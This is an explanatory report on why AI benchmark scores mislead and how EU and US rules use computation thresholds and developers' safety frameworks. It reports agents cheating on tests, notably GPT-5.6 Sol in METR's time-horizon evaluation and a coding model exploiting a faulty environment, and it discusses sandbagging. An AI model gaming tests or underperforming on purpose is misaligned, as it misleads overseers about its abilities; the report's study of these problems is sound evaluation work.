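| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena replied that testing a model on a fixed set of requests with an AI judge is different from testing it in the arena, so the result doesn't show how far a model would rise in the arena's rankings. It is still a clear case of training aimed at a benchmark, because the win rate more than doubled on requests in the arena's style while the score on an unrelated test stayed about the same or fell slightly.

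### The software around the model

A model needs a scaffold to repair a program. A scaffold is software that gives the model instructions, lets it open files and run commands, and feeds the results back to it. The same model can get very different scores on the same tasks with different scaffolds.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, found that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* calls this the largest influence on performance in that test. The scores ranged from about 55% to 72%, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. A rule triggered at 65% would therefore have applied to either model with one scaffold but not with another.

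Scores also depend on other test conditions. In February 2026, Epoch AI improved its own scaffold and test environments for this benchmark and changed the limit on how much text a model could process. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, scores rose so much that its main graph no longer shows the earlier results by default. The Chinese company MiniMax reported that its model's score on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 points depending on whether the test used MiniMax's own connection to the model or the standard one.

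The way answers are marked can also affect a score. When Artificial Analysis first tested the smaller Llama 4 model, Scout, its marking software didn't recognise multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". The Decoder reports that accepting them raised Scout's Intelligence Index from 36 to 43, but raised that of the larger model, Maverick, by only one point.

Some score differences that look like effects of the test conditions are due to chance. Epoch AI ran one of OpenAI's open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, a science test with 198 questions, using various instructions and settings. The model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference. A single score at that level has a standard error of about three points.

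A developer's published score may be higher than an independent examiner's without any dishonesty, because the developer knows its own model and can adjust the test conditions until they suit it. The examiner may publish a score that is too low, since many faults in the test conditions lower scores. When Epoch AI tested the open-weight model GLM-4.6 through 15 companies that host it, scores on GPQA Diamond ranged from about 80% to below 40%. Some hosts returned errors or cut answers short, and Epoch AI counted those as wrong for this experiment, though it normally repeats such tests until they work.

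It is hard to say which scaffold gives the right score. Epoch AI recommends using a single standard scaffold to compare models, and leading commercial products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, to measure the most that current AI can do. A standard scaffold may suit one model better than another. A custom scaffold may show what a model can really do, but repeatedly adjusting it to raise the benchmark score is another form of test reuse.

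### Passing without doing the task

Automatic checks can only approximate what the people who set a task want. Agents sometimes pass a test by exploiting its faults or breaking its rules, without doing the task. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench because a badly set-up test environment gave it access to existing solutions. The model attracted a good deal of attention before anyone noticed the fault.

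This problem badly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a skilled person would need for the task, not how long the model runs. The test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

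GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested with its usual scaffold. METR (2026) therefore calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| What METR did with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
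| Counted it as success | More than 270 hours | – |

The highest of the three figures is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same attempts. METR doesn't regard any of them as a robust measurement.

Counting cheating as failure, like the Anti-Hack score, gives no credit for tasks that the model could have done honestly, which lowers the estimate. Any cheating that METR missed would raise it, so the true figure could be on either side of 11.3 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids having to guess, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

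The test was also running out of difficult tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described it as nearly saturated, even after METR added longer tasks. Estimates of 71 or 270 hours come from extending a trend far beyond the tasks the model attempted, so changing the marks on a few of the longest tasks can shift the estimates a great deal.

METR still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It concluded that the model had not, because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that its abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. This is a sensible judgement rather than a measurement, and it relies partly on the developer's own results. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its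 conclusions.

A model may cheat without its developer wanting it to or knowing that it has. METR thinks that how often a model cheats can depend on the wording of the task and the instructions in the scaffold, as well as on the model's own tendencies. The same model's score could therefore be inflated in one laboratory but not in another.

An agent can also pass a benchmark's tests without breaking any rules and still produce work that nobody would use. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four people who maintain three of the software projects in SWE-bench Verified, covering 95 of its 500 tasks, reviewed solutions by AI models. They would have rejected many solutions that had passed the automatic tests.

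### Which gains are legitimate?

A gain in score is legitimate if users get the improvement it leads them to expect. Better training data can meet this standard, and so can a better scaffold if the developer supplies it with the model. Training on multiple-choice questions meets it for users who need such questions answered, but not for those who take the score as a measure of general knowledge.

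A misleading score doesn't always mean that the developer was dishonest. Trying 27 versions of a model is ordinary development work, but the developer misleads readers by publishing the luckiest score as if it were the only one, or by letting them think that it belongs to a different version. An agent's cheating can make a score false even when the developer has done nothing wrong.

Suppose three developers each raise their score on a coding benchmark from 55% to 65%. The first writes a better scaffold and gives it to all its customers. The second publishes the score of a version it will never release. The third developer's agent exploits faults in a tenth of the tasks, and nobody at the company notices. Only the first developer's customers will see any improvement, but a law with a trigger at 60% would apply to all three developers.

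## Do private test sets solve the problem?

Artificial Analysis and others have moved towards private tests mainly because developers can't train a model on questions they don't have. In 2023 the engineer Horace He gave GPT-4 some of the easiest problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. GPT-4 solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones, which Truong and colleagues cite as a sign of memorisation.

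Hiding the questions does less to prevent other ways of raising a score. A developer who knows that a private test has four-option questions can still train on similar questions, adjust the scaffold, or test many versions of the model and publish the best score.

### The incentive argument

Truong and colleagues argue that secrecy also changes what developers choose to work on. They draw on economic models in which an organiser sets a test and a participant then decides where to put its effort. One 2018 model, by the economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer, covers the case where participants don't know how much each part of a test will count.

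Suppose a developer has ten units of effort, and each unit adds one point to its model's score in either coding or science. If coding counts for 80% of the final score and science for 20%, spending all ten units on coding raises the final score by eight points, while an even split raises it by only five. The developer will work on coding alone. Now suppose the organiser announces that it will toss a coin to decide which subject counts for 80%. Spending all ten units on coding will then add either eight points or two, while an even split will add five for certain. Both options average five points, so a developer that dislikes risk will work on both subjects. Ederer and colleagues showed that this can work better than any scheme with published weights if the developer dislikes risk and knows more than the organiser about which subject it can improve most easily.

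In other models from the same literature, secrecy can do harm. Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues found a "price of opacity", meaning that hiding a scoring rule can make its results less accurate, particularly when the organiser doesn't know what participants believe about the rule. For example, if developers wrongly guess that a hidden science test is mostly physics, they may neglect biology. Yahav Bechavod and colleagues found that participants who share information can work out parts of a hidden rule, which puts those with less information at a disadvantage.

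Truong and colleagues conclude that some secrecy is better than none in most of the models. But they apply this research to AI benchmarks by analogy, so it gives a reason to expect broader improvement but doesn't show that it happens. The improvement would also be only as broad as the test that developers expect. A hidden mathematics test gives them a reason to improve their systems' mathematical ability generally, but not their other abilities.

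### Do private tests last longer?

If private tests resisted overfitting, we might expect them to go on separating the best models for longer. Akhtar and colleagues looked for this in 60 text benchmarks. For each one they took the scores of the five leading models and calculated

*R* = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

and then a saturation index, exp(−*R*²). The index is close to 1 when chance could explain the differences between the top five. It was 0.7 or more, which they count as high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Private benchmarks saturated about as much as public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers not to rely on hidden questions alone.

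However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate among private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%. The study could therefore have missed a very large difference between private and public benchmarks.

The index also depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions in the formula with its square root, because some benchmarks have thousands of times as many questions as others. On MATH-500, where the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, this gives an index of 0.92, compared with 0.14 using the ordinary standard error. When they tried the ordinary formula on all 60 benchmarks, more than 80% moved to a different category of saturation, though mostly to a neighbouring one, and the order of the benchmarks changed little.

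Even a much larger study of this kind couldn't show that private tests are as contaminated as public ones, because tests also saturate when models really improve. A public test and a private test could saturate at the same speed, the public one because models memorised it and the private one because they got better.

FrontierMath, one of the 60, consists of several hundred very hard mathematics problems written for Epoch AI, all but 12 of them private. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of the main set and 88% of the hardest problems, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI was the only AI company with special access to the problems, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain Anthropic's lead. Scores are approaching the maximum mainly because models have become much better at mathematics.

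Replacing questions doesn't necessarily keep the top models' scores apart either. LiveBench, whose makers update it regularly to limit contamination, had a saturation index of 0.99. Its scores had stagnated, with the top five models within about one point of each other at around 79%. Saturation was most consistently associated with a benchmark's age and a small number of questions.

### How hidden questions get out

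Testing a commercial model usually means sending its developer the questions. Scale AI, which runs a set of private leaderboards called SEAL, tries to address this by excluding models whose developers may already have received its questions through earlier testing. A private test is therefore most trustworthy the first time it is run on a developer's models.

Even a careful examiner may have little choice but to send private questions to the company whose model it is testing. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes how Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after technical problems interrupted its usual method. The 48 problems included 20 that Epoch AI was otherwise keeping from OpenAI. The website would have received the questions but not the official answers. There is no sign that OpenAI made use of the questions, though an outside examiner can't check what a company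 keeps.

Developers can also learn about a private test set from their scores, as the majority-vote attack shows. The defences limit how much they learn from each attempt, but don't help if the developer already has the questions.

The owner of a private test may have a conflict of interest. Scale AI, for example, ranks AI developers' models and also sells training data to those developers. Truong and colleagues point out that this training data could contain tasks similar to those in its tests. Its customers' models would then have been trained on the kinds of tasks being tested, even if nobody had leaked a question.

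### Who could see FrontierMath?

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI said its new model o3 had scored 25% on the benchmark, up from a previous best of 2%. At about the same time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, but it didn't explain what OpenAI had received in return. By 21 January, the business press had covered the dispute (Meyer 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*).

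In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the questions. A month after the o3 announcement, Epoch AI was still finalising that set, so the intended independent check was not yet ready.

The contract barred Epoch AI from publicly naming OpenAI without OpenAI's permission. Epoch AI could still have told the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but it admitted that many of them didn't know the details. In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI also noted that OpenAI employees had publicly called the benchmark "strongly held out", and said it thought this description was fair.

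OpenAI denied having used the problems to guide o3's development. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had also agreed, but only verbally, not to train on them. Keeping that promise would not rule out test reuse, which a developer with the answers can do without training on the problems.

Nobody outside the two organisations could tell whether o3's score was inflated. For later models there is some evidence, because Epoch AI compared their results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with their results on the rest. The figures for GPT-5.4 Pro come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*:

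| Model | Problems | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score where it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 (the hardest) | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Overfitting would make the third column higher than the fourth. It was higher only on Tiers 1–3, where the ten-point difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points and could easily be due to chance. On Tier 4 both models did much better on the problems OpenAI couldn't see, perhaps because those problems happened to be easier. Results for models from other companies, which had no access to either group of problems, would help show whether they were.

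These results show no sign that access helped OpenAI's models, but the groups are too small to rule out a benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the difference on Tiers 1–3 runs from about −5 to 25 points.

The arrangement arose because the benchmark was expensive to build. Epoch AI says that a benchmark of this size needs substantial resources and that it approached several possible funders. Contributors reportedly received $300 to $1,000 per problem, so 350 problems would cost $105,000 to $350,000, before any spending on review or model testing. AI companies have the money and an interest in good tests, so benchmark makers will often be tempted to take funding from the companies whose models they test.

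### Mistakes that outsiders can't find

Keeping test questions secret also hides errors in them. Second reviewers for Epoch AI originally checked a random sample of FrontierMath problems and found errors in about one in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. A full audit in 2026 found errors in 42% of problems.

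Epoch AI corrected 135 problems in its FrontierMath benchmark and removed 12, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. All scores rose, though the ranking of models stayed similar. For more than a year, readers had been comparing models on a test with faults in two-fifths of its problems, and they could inspect only the few public problems.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that one of those public problems was misstated and that several models had been giving the right answer to the question as written. On a 48-problem test like Tier 4, one such mistake lowers an affected model's score by about two percentage points.

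Anyone who doubts a result on a public benchmark can inspect the questions, though faults may not be found quickly. SWE-bench Verified was public for 18 months before OpenAI announced how many of its tests were defective.

### Private questions, public design

Truong and colleagues think benchmark makers can keep most of the benefits of secrecy, while giving outsiders more reason to trust the results, by hiding a benchmark's content and publishing its design. The content is the questions, the answers, the marking rules and the formula that combines the marks. The design is a statement of what the benchmark is meant to measure, together with the evidence that it does so.

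The SAT has been proposed as a model for private AI benchmarks. The College Board, which runs it, keeps the current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades, including results for different demographic groups. Outsiders can use this evidence to judge whether the test measures anything useful without seeing any questions.

The closest technical example is the face-recognition testing run by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies submit their algorithms, and NIST tests them all on the same images in the same environment. It often keeps the images secret even after the test ends. It publishes its protocols, along with how often each system matches two different people or fails to match two pictures of the same person. It has also published analyses of how errors vary by race, age and sex.

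NIST has no commercial stake in the results, and because companies send their software to NIST, it doesn't have to send them the images. Testing a leading AI model this way would require its developer to hand over a copy, or to run it on computers where the developer couldn't record the questions. Most developers of closed models would be reluctant to hand over a copy, and preventing them from recording the questions takes specialised equipment and agreement on who controls it.

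Publishing a benchmark's design doesn't expose faulty questions, since even a well-specified benchmark can have errors in its answer key. The organiser would still need to have outside experts check the questions and answers in confidence, or publish old questions as it replaced them. Truong and colleagues would also hide the scoring thresholds. That may suit a leaderboard, but a law would normally have to tell developers what score triggers a duty.

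### New questions every six months

*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, by Liang, Yu and colleagues, describes ArxivRoll, which generates new tests automatically so that no test has to stay secret permanently. It takes passages from recent papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, and turns them into three kinds of question. The model has to put shuffled sentences in order, fill gaps with the right sentences, or choose the passage that comes next. After testing the models, the designers publish the questions and don't reuse them in private tests. They plan to repeat this every six months.

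Automatic generation makes the tests cheap to produce and fairly consistent. When Liang and colleagues generated 32 versions of a test from the same computer science papers, one model's scores had a standard deviation below one percentage point. Anyone can examine the questions afterwards. But the papers are public as soon as they appear, so the training data of a model trained shortly before the test could include the passages, even if nobody had seen the questions.

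ArxivRoll is less successful as a measure of overfitting. For a public benchmark and a private test in the same field, its "rugged score" is based on

2 × (public score − private score) / (public score + private score)

A model that scored 80% on the public benchmark and 30% on the private test would get 0.91. Liang and colleagues interpret high values as overestimation, and report 1.41 for Qwen2.5-72B and 1.27 for Phi-3-mini. But answering a school mathematics problem and reordering sentences from a mathematics paper are different tasks, so a model could do much better on the first even if its public score isn't inflated.

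Some of the low private scores probably result from how the test limited and graded replies. Phi-3-mini got between 3% and 7% on the sentence-ordering questions, while guessing would get about 25% if the questions have four options, as the published example does. The researchers limited each reply to 50 tokens and required an exact match, so a model that began with an explanation could have run out of space before answering. The scores of commercial models are also imprecise, with standard errors of roughly five to nine points in each field.

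### Questions for a single use

Experts can write harder questions than an automatic system can, but this is expensive if each question can be used only once. In 2026 a group of mathematicians collected new research problems and paid experts to grade AI-written proofs. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the graders met at Harvard for two days of intensive review, whereas reviewing an ordinary proof often takes half a year or more. One organiser called grading "a painful, thankless task". Only four entrants took part, one from OpenAI and three from university groups.

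Benchmarks can also avoid leaked answers by using unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* is a set of 68 public problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, so the organiser needs neither an answer key nor expert graders. This protection against leaks lasts only until someone solves the problems. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which solved many of the 68 problems, and later models may train on those proofs.

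These approaches differ in what they cost and in how much readers have to take on trust:

| Approach | Money | Comparison over time | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed private questions, public design | High at first, lower until the questions need replacing | Easy while the questions stay the same | Readers rely on the organiser for secrecy and correct answers |
| Automatic tests, published after use | Low | Needs the same models in several rounds | Readers can check the questions afterwards |
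| Expert questions, used once | High every time | Difficult, with few entrants and new problems | Readers rely on the graders' judgement |
| Unsolved problems with computer-checked proofs | Low for grading, possibly high for running the models | Difficult, because solved problems lose their value | Readers can check the proofs themselves |

Being able to compare scores over time matters most when a rule uses a fixed threshold. Suppose a law applies to models that score at least 60%, and the organiser replaces the questions with a new set that is four points harder. A model that would have scored 62% on the old set now scores 58%, so the law doesn't apply to it. The organiser can correct for this by testing some older models on both sets and adding the average difference to every score on the new set.

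That correction assumes that the older models' scores on the old questions were accurate. If those models had trained on the old questions, their scores would have been inflated, and part of their four-point drop would come from losing that inflation rather than from harder questions. Adding four points to every new score would then carry the old inflation over to the new test. The organiser can avoid this by using only models released before the old questions were.

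## Which AI rules depend on capability scores?

None of the main AI laws and orders in the EU and the US changes a developer's duties solely because a model reaches a certain score on a public benchmark. Most of them start with the amount of computation used to train a model. One US executive order aims to assign models to an official category based on a test result, but the test is secret and the scheme is voluntary.

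Scores matter at a later stage, when large developers judge their models against their own safety frameworks. Several laws require developers to write these frameworks and make these judgements, and benchmarks, including some public ones, are part of the evidence.

| Rule | What brings a model under it | Who decides | Is a public benchmark score enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "High-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP | The developer must notify the European Commission, which can also designate models itself | No |
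| California, New York and Illinois laws | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer does the sum and the state enforces the law | No |
| Federal bill before Congress | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for companies that earn and spend more | The developer, overseen by the Commerce Department | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | A classified test of hacking ability | The director of the National Security Agency | No |
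| Company safety frameworks | A dangerous ability described in words | The company | No, but it can count as evidence |

### The EU's unnamed benchmarks

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable of the models that can do many kinds of task. These developers must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

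Article 51 of the Act determines which models these are. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with appropriate methods "including indicators and benchmarks". The article doesn't name a benchmark or give a score.

The Act's introductory recitals, which help courts and officials interpret it, define high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 111*). This is closer to a ranking than a fixed threshold. Suppose the best model's score on a suitable test is 70% in January and 90% in December. A model that scores 70% would have high-impact capabilities if released in January but perhaps not if released in December, although it would be just as dangerous in either month.

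Nobody has said which test to use, so in practice the Act relies on a second provision, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that its model is an exception that doesn't pose a systemic risk, and low benchmark scores could support that argument.

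A model trained with too little computation to trigger the presumption can still have high-impact capabilities, and its developer would then have the same duty to notify the Commission. If such a model matched the leading models on every well-known benchmark, the Commission would have a strong reason to look into it. But the developer could reply that the scores were inflated or that the benchmarks were the wrong ones, and Article 51 has no figure that would settle the argument.

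The Commission can also designate a model, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what it should consider, including results on benchmarks and other evaluations, the model's size, its training data and computation, the kinds of input and output it handles, and how many people and businesses use it. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, but there is no numerical threshold for benchmark results.

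### Has the Commission filled the gap?

Article 51 requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts to change the thresholds and "supplement benchmarks and indicators" when technological progress makes this necessary. Delegated acts are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers a law gives it. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block a delegated act within three months.

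The Commission could use this power to create a trigger based directly on scores, for example by naming three tests and treating any model above a certain average as having high-impact capabilities. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 contains no such trigger. It keeps the original threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and shows no changes to Article 51 from the Digital Omnibus, the EU's 2026 package of amendments to the Act.

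According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, any benchmarks the Commission did name should, like thresholds, be "strong predictors" of how general and capable a model is and of the systemic risk it poses. A benchmark whose questions have leaked would predict a model's capabilities poorly. A school mathematics benchmark might predict general ability quite well but be little use for predicting whether a model could help someone attack a power station.

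### A proposal for a score trigger

The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published a detailed proposal for such a test. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest combining scores from several existing benchmarks into one measure of general capability. Their examples are MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, HumanEval and the hardest level of MATH.

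They would set the weights by principal components analysis, a standard statistical method for finding what a set of measurements has in common. In its simplest form, the analyst collects many models' scores on each benchmark and converts each score to *z*, the number of standard deviations by which it is above or below the average model's. The combined score is

*S* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*z*ₘ

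The method sets the weights *w* so that *S* varies as much as possible across models, with the squares of the weights summing to 1. Benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together get large weights, while a benchmark whose scores vary independently of the others gets a small one.

An enforcement authority would then pick a reference model, considering law, policy and risk, and base the threshold on that model's result. With two equally weighted benchmarks, each weight is about 0.71. If the reference model is one standard deviation above average on both, its combined score is about 1.41. A new model that is 0.8 standard deviations above average on one and 1.1 on the other scores 1.34 and stays below the threshold. If it improves by 0.2 on either benchmark, its score rises to 1.48 and exceeds the threshold.

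A combined score is harder to distort by overfitting than a single test score, since a developer would have to overfit several benchmarks to move the total very far. But principal components analysis would count a shared improvement as general capability even if it came from practice with a test format. MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond are both multiple-choice tests, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that practice with that format can raise scores on several such tests at once.

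The choice of benchmarks is also a problem. All four are public, and Baidu's base model both reproduced almost all of HumanEval and got full marks on it, so that test can't measure any further improvement. Hobbhahn and colleagues anticipate some of this. They want a multidisciplinary group of experts to oversee the choice of benchmarks, and the method to be updated every six months. They also propose measures to stop companies from deliberately underperforming, which is the more obvious temptation when a high score brings extra duties.

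A companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes adding safety benchmarks to the capability trigger, so that regulators would consider specific dangers as well as general ability. It says the available safety benchmarks are still in development. The European Commission (2025) says the research series informed its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models, but the proposed triggers are not law.

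### What the Code of Practice asks for

Once a model is classified as a systemic risk, its developer has to evaluate it, and benchmarks become more important. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how a developer can show it is meeting its duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show some other way that it complies with the Act.

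The Code covers four main kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over AI. For each, signatories must define measurable levels of risk in advance and decide which they would accept. They must normally define these levels by what the model can do, but the Code leaves the actual thresholds to the developer.

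Signatories then have to test the model with up-to-date methods. The Code's examples include question sets and benchmarks, but also red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. A developer that reported only its score on a public quiz about viruses would struggle to show that it had used the best available methods.

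The Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. Internal validity means that the result is true in the test setting and not a product of faulty methods, so a score inflated by leaked answers fails this standard. External validity means that the result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test, which may not be the case if practice with the test's format inflated the score.

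Under the Code, testers must also work as hard to bring out a model's capabilities as a realistic attacker would, and they must reduce the chance that the model is sandbagging. So the EU's rules deal with misleading scores mainly during this testing, after a model has been classified. A signatory's test results can change which safeguards it needs under its own framework, but the Code sets no benchmark score at which a particular safeguard becomes compulsory.

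### Ten times more computation in America

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most powerful AI models. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, all three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Only a few models exceed the states' threshold so far, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

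Benchmark scores don't affect this definition. All three laws cover a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP even if it does badly on every published hacking benchmark, and none of them covers a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even if it gets full marks.

The laws put heavier duties on large companies. In California and Illinois, a "large frontier developer" is one with annual revenue above $500 million. The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires such a company to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, the company must also summarise its risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. From January 2028 it will need an independent audit every year, which neither of the other states requires. The Illinois attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies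 that don't comply.

California's law, passed in 2025, is more specific. It requires large developers to define, in their frameworks, the thresholds they use to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law itself is based on computation, so capability scores enter it through these thresholds. The state decides which companies need a framework but leaves each company to decide what counts as a dangerous capability and which tests to run. A company that ignores its own framework may be breaking the law.

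### The FRONTIER Act

Congress may replace much of this with a national rule. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, writes that it would set obligations according to what a system can do. The definitions in the bill work differently. A frontier model is any broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the duties of its developer depend on money:

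| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed organisation to verify that its risk controls are adequate |

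Under the bill, a new official in the Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to consider advances in algorithms and hardware. This is odd because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation, which would normally be a reason to lower the thresholds. The European Commission can raise or lower its own threshold.

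Benchmarks return in two of the bill's requirements for large developers. Developers must identify the risk thresholds they use to decide whether a model has a capability that could cause a catastrophe, and then assess each model against those thresholds. The bill defines catastrophes to include a single incident in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. But it leaves each company to decide what test result would show that a model could do this, subject to minimum requirements that the Commerce Department would write.

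To get a licence, a verification organisation would have to tell the government which benchmarks and methods it planned to use and how it would keep them up to date. It could lose the licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. This provision is sensible because benchmarks saturate quickly, but the bill doesn't mention leaked questions or test reuse.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that a verification organisation that concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict or suspend the model's use. The Secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could challenge it. A benchmark score could be part of the evidence at each step, but the organisation and the Secretary would both have to conclude that the model was dangerous before its use could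 be restricted or suspended.

The bill is not close to becoming law. Its sponsors introduced it in July 2026 as H.R. 9925, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was instead rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

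### From a sentence to a test

Because so many laws defer to developers' own frameworks, those frameworks influence the use of scores more than the laws do. They are also becoming more closely tied to the laws. OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed its bill, and Mondaq describes the framework as expressly designed to meet the requirements of all three states.

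Companies usually write their capability thresholds in words. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reached the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Nobody can test that directly, because the test would involve asking novices to make a weapon.

The company therefore has to start from the threat and ask what a novice would need to do, such as find a method, obtain materials and fix experiments that go wrong. It then looks for safe tests that resemble those steps, such as questions about why a harmless laboratory procedure failed. Finally, it chooses a result that would be worrying. Each of these choices can be wrong even if the model's score is accurate. For example, a model might answer questions about failed experiments very well and still not be much help to a novice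 in a laboratory.

OpenAI's 2025 framework had two stages of testing. Automated tests came first, each with an "indicative threshold", a result the company had chosen in advance as a sign that the model might have reached the capability level. Slower and more expensive studies could then confirm or contradict that result. An internal group of safety advisers reviewed all the evidence and made a recommendation. The company's leaders made the decision, so a score could prompt closer investigation but did not determine the outcome.

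Google DeepMind has used a similar buffer. Its Frontier Safety Framework describes "critical capability levels", and its testers set a lower "alert threshold" meant to warn them before a model reaches one. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks but not the critical level. Reaching the alert threshold meant more frequent testing and preparation, but Google could still release the model.

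### A public benchmark as a rule-out test

Anthropic used a public benchmark to help check whether Claude Opus 4 had reached a capability threshold, according to the model's May 2025 system card, a document describing a new model and the developer's tests of it. Anthropic's policy at the time had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. As an early checkpoint, Anthropic looked at whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that would take a person two to eight hours.

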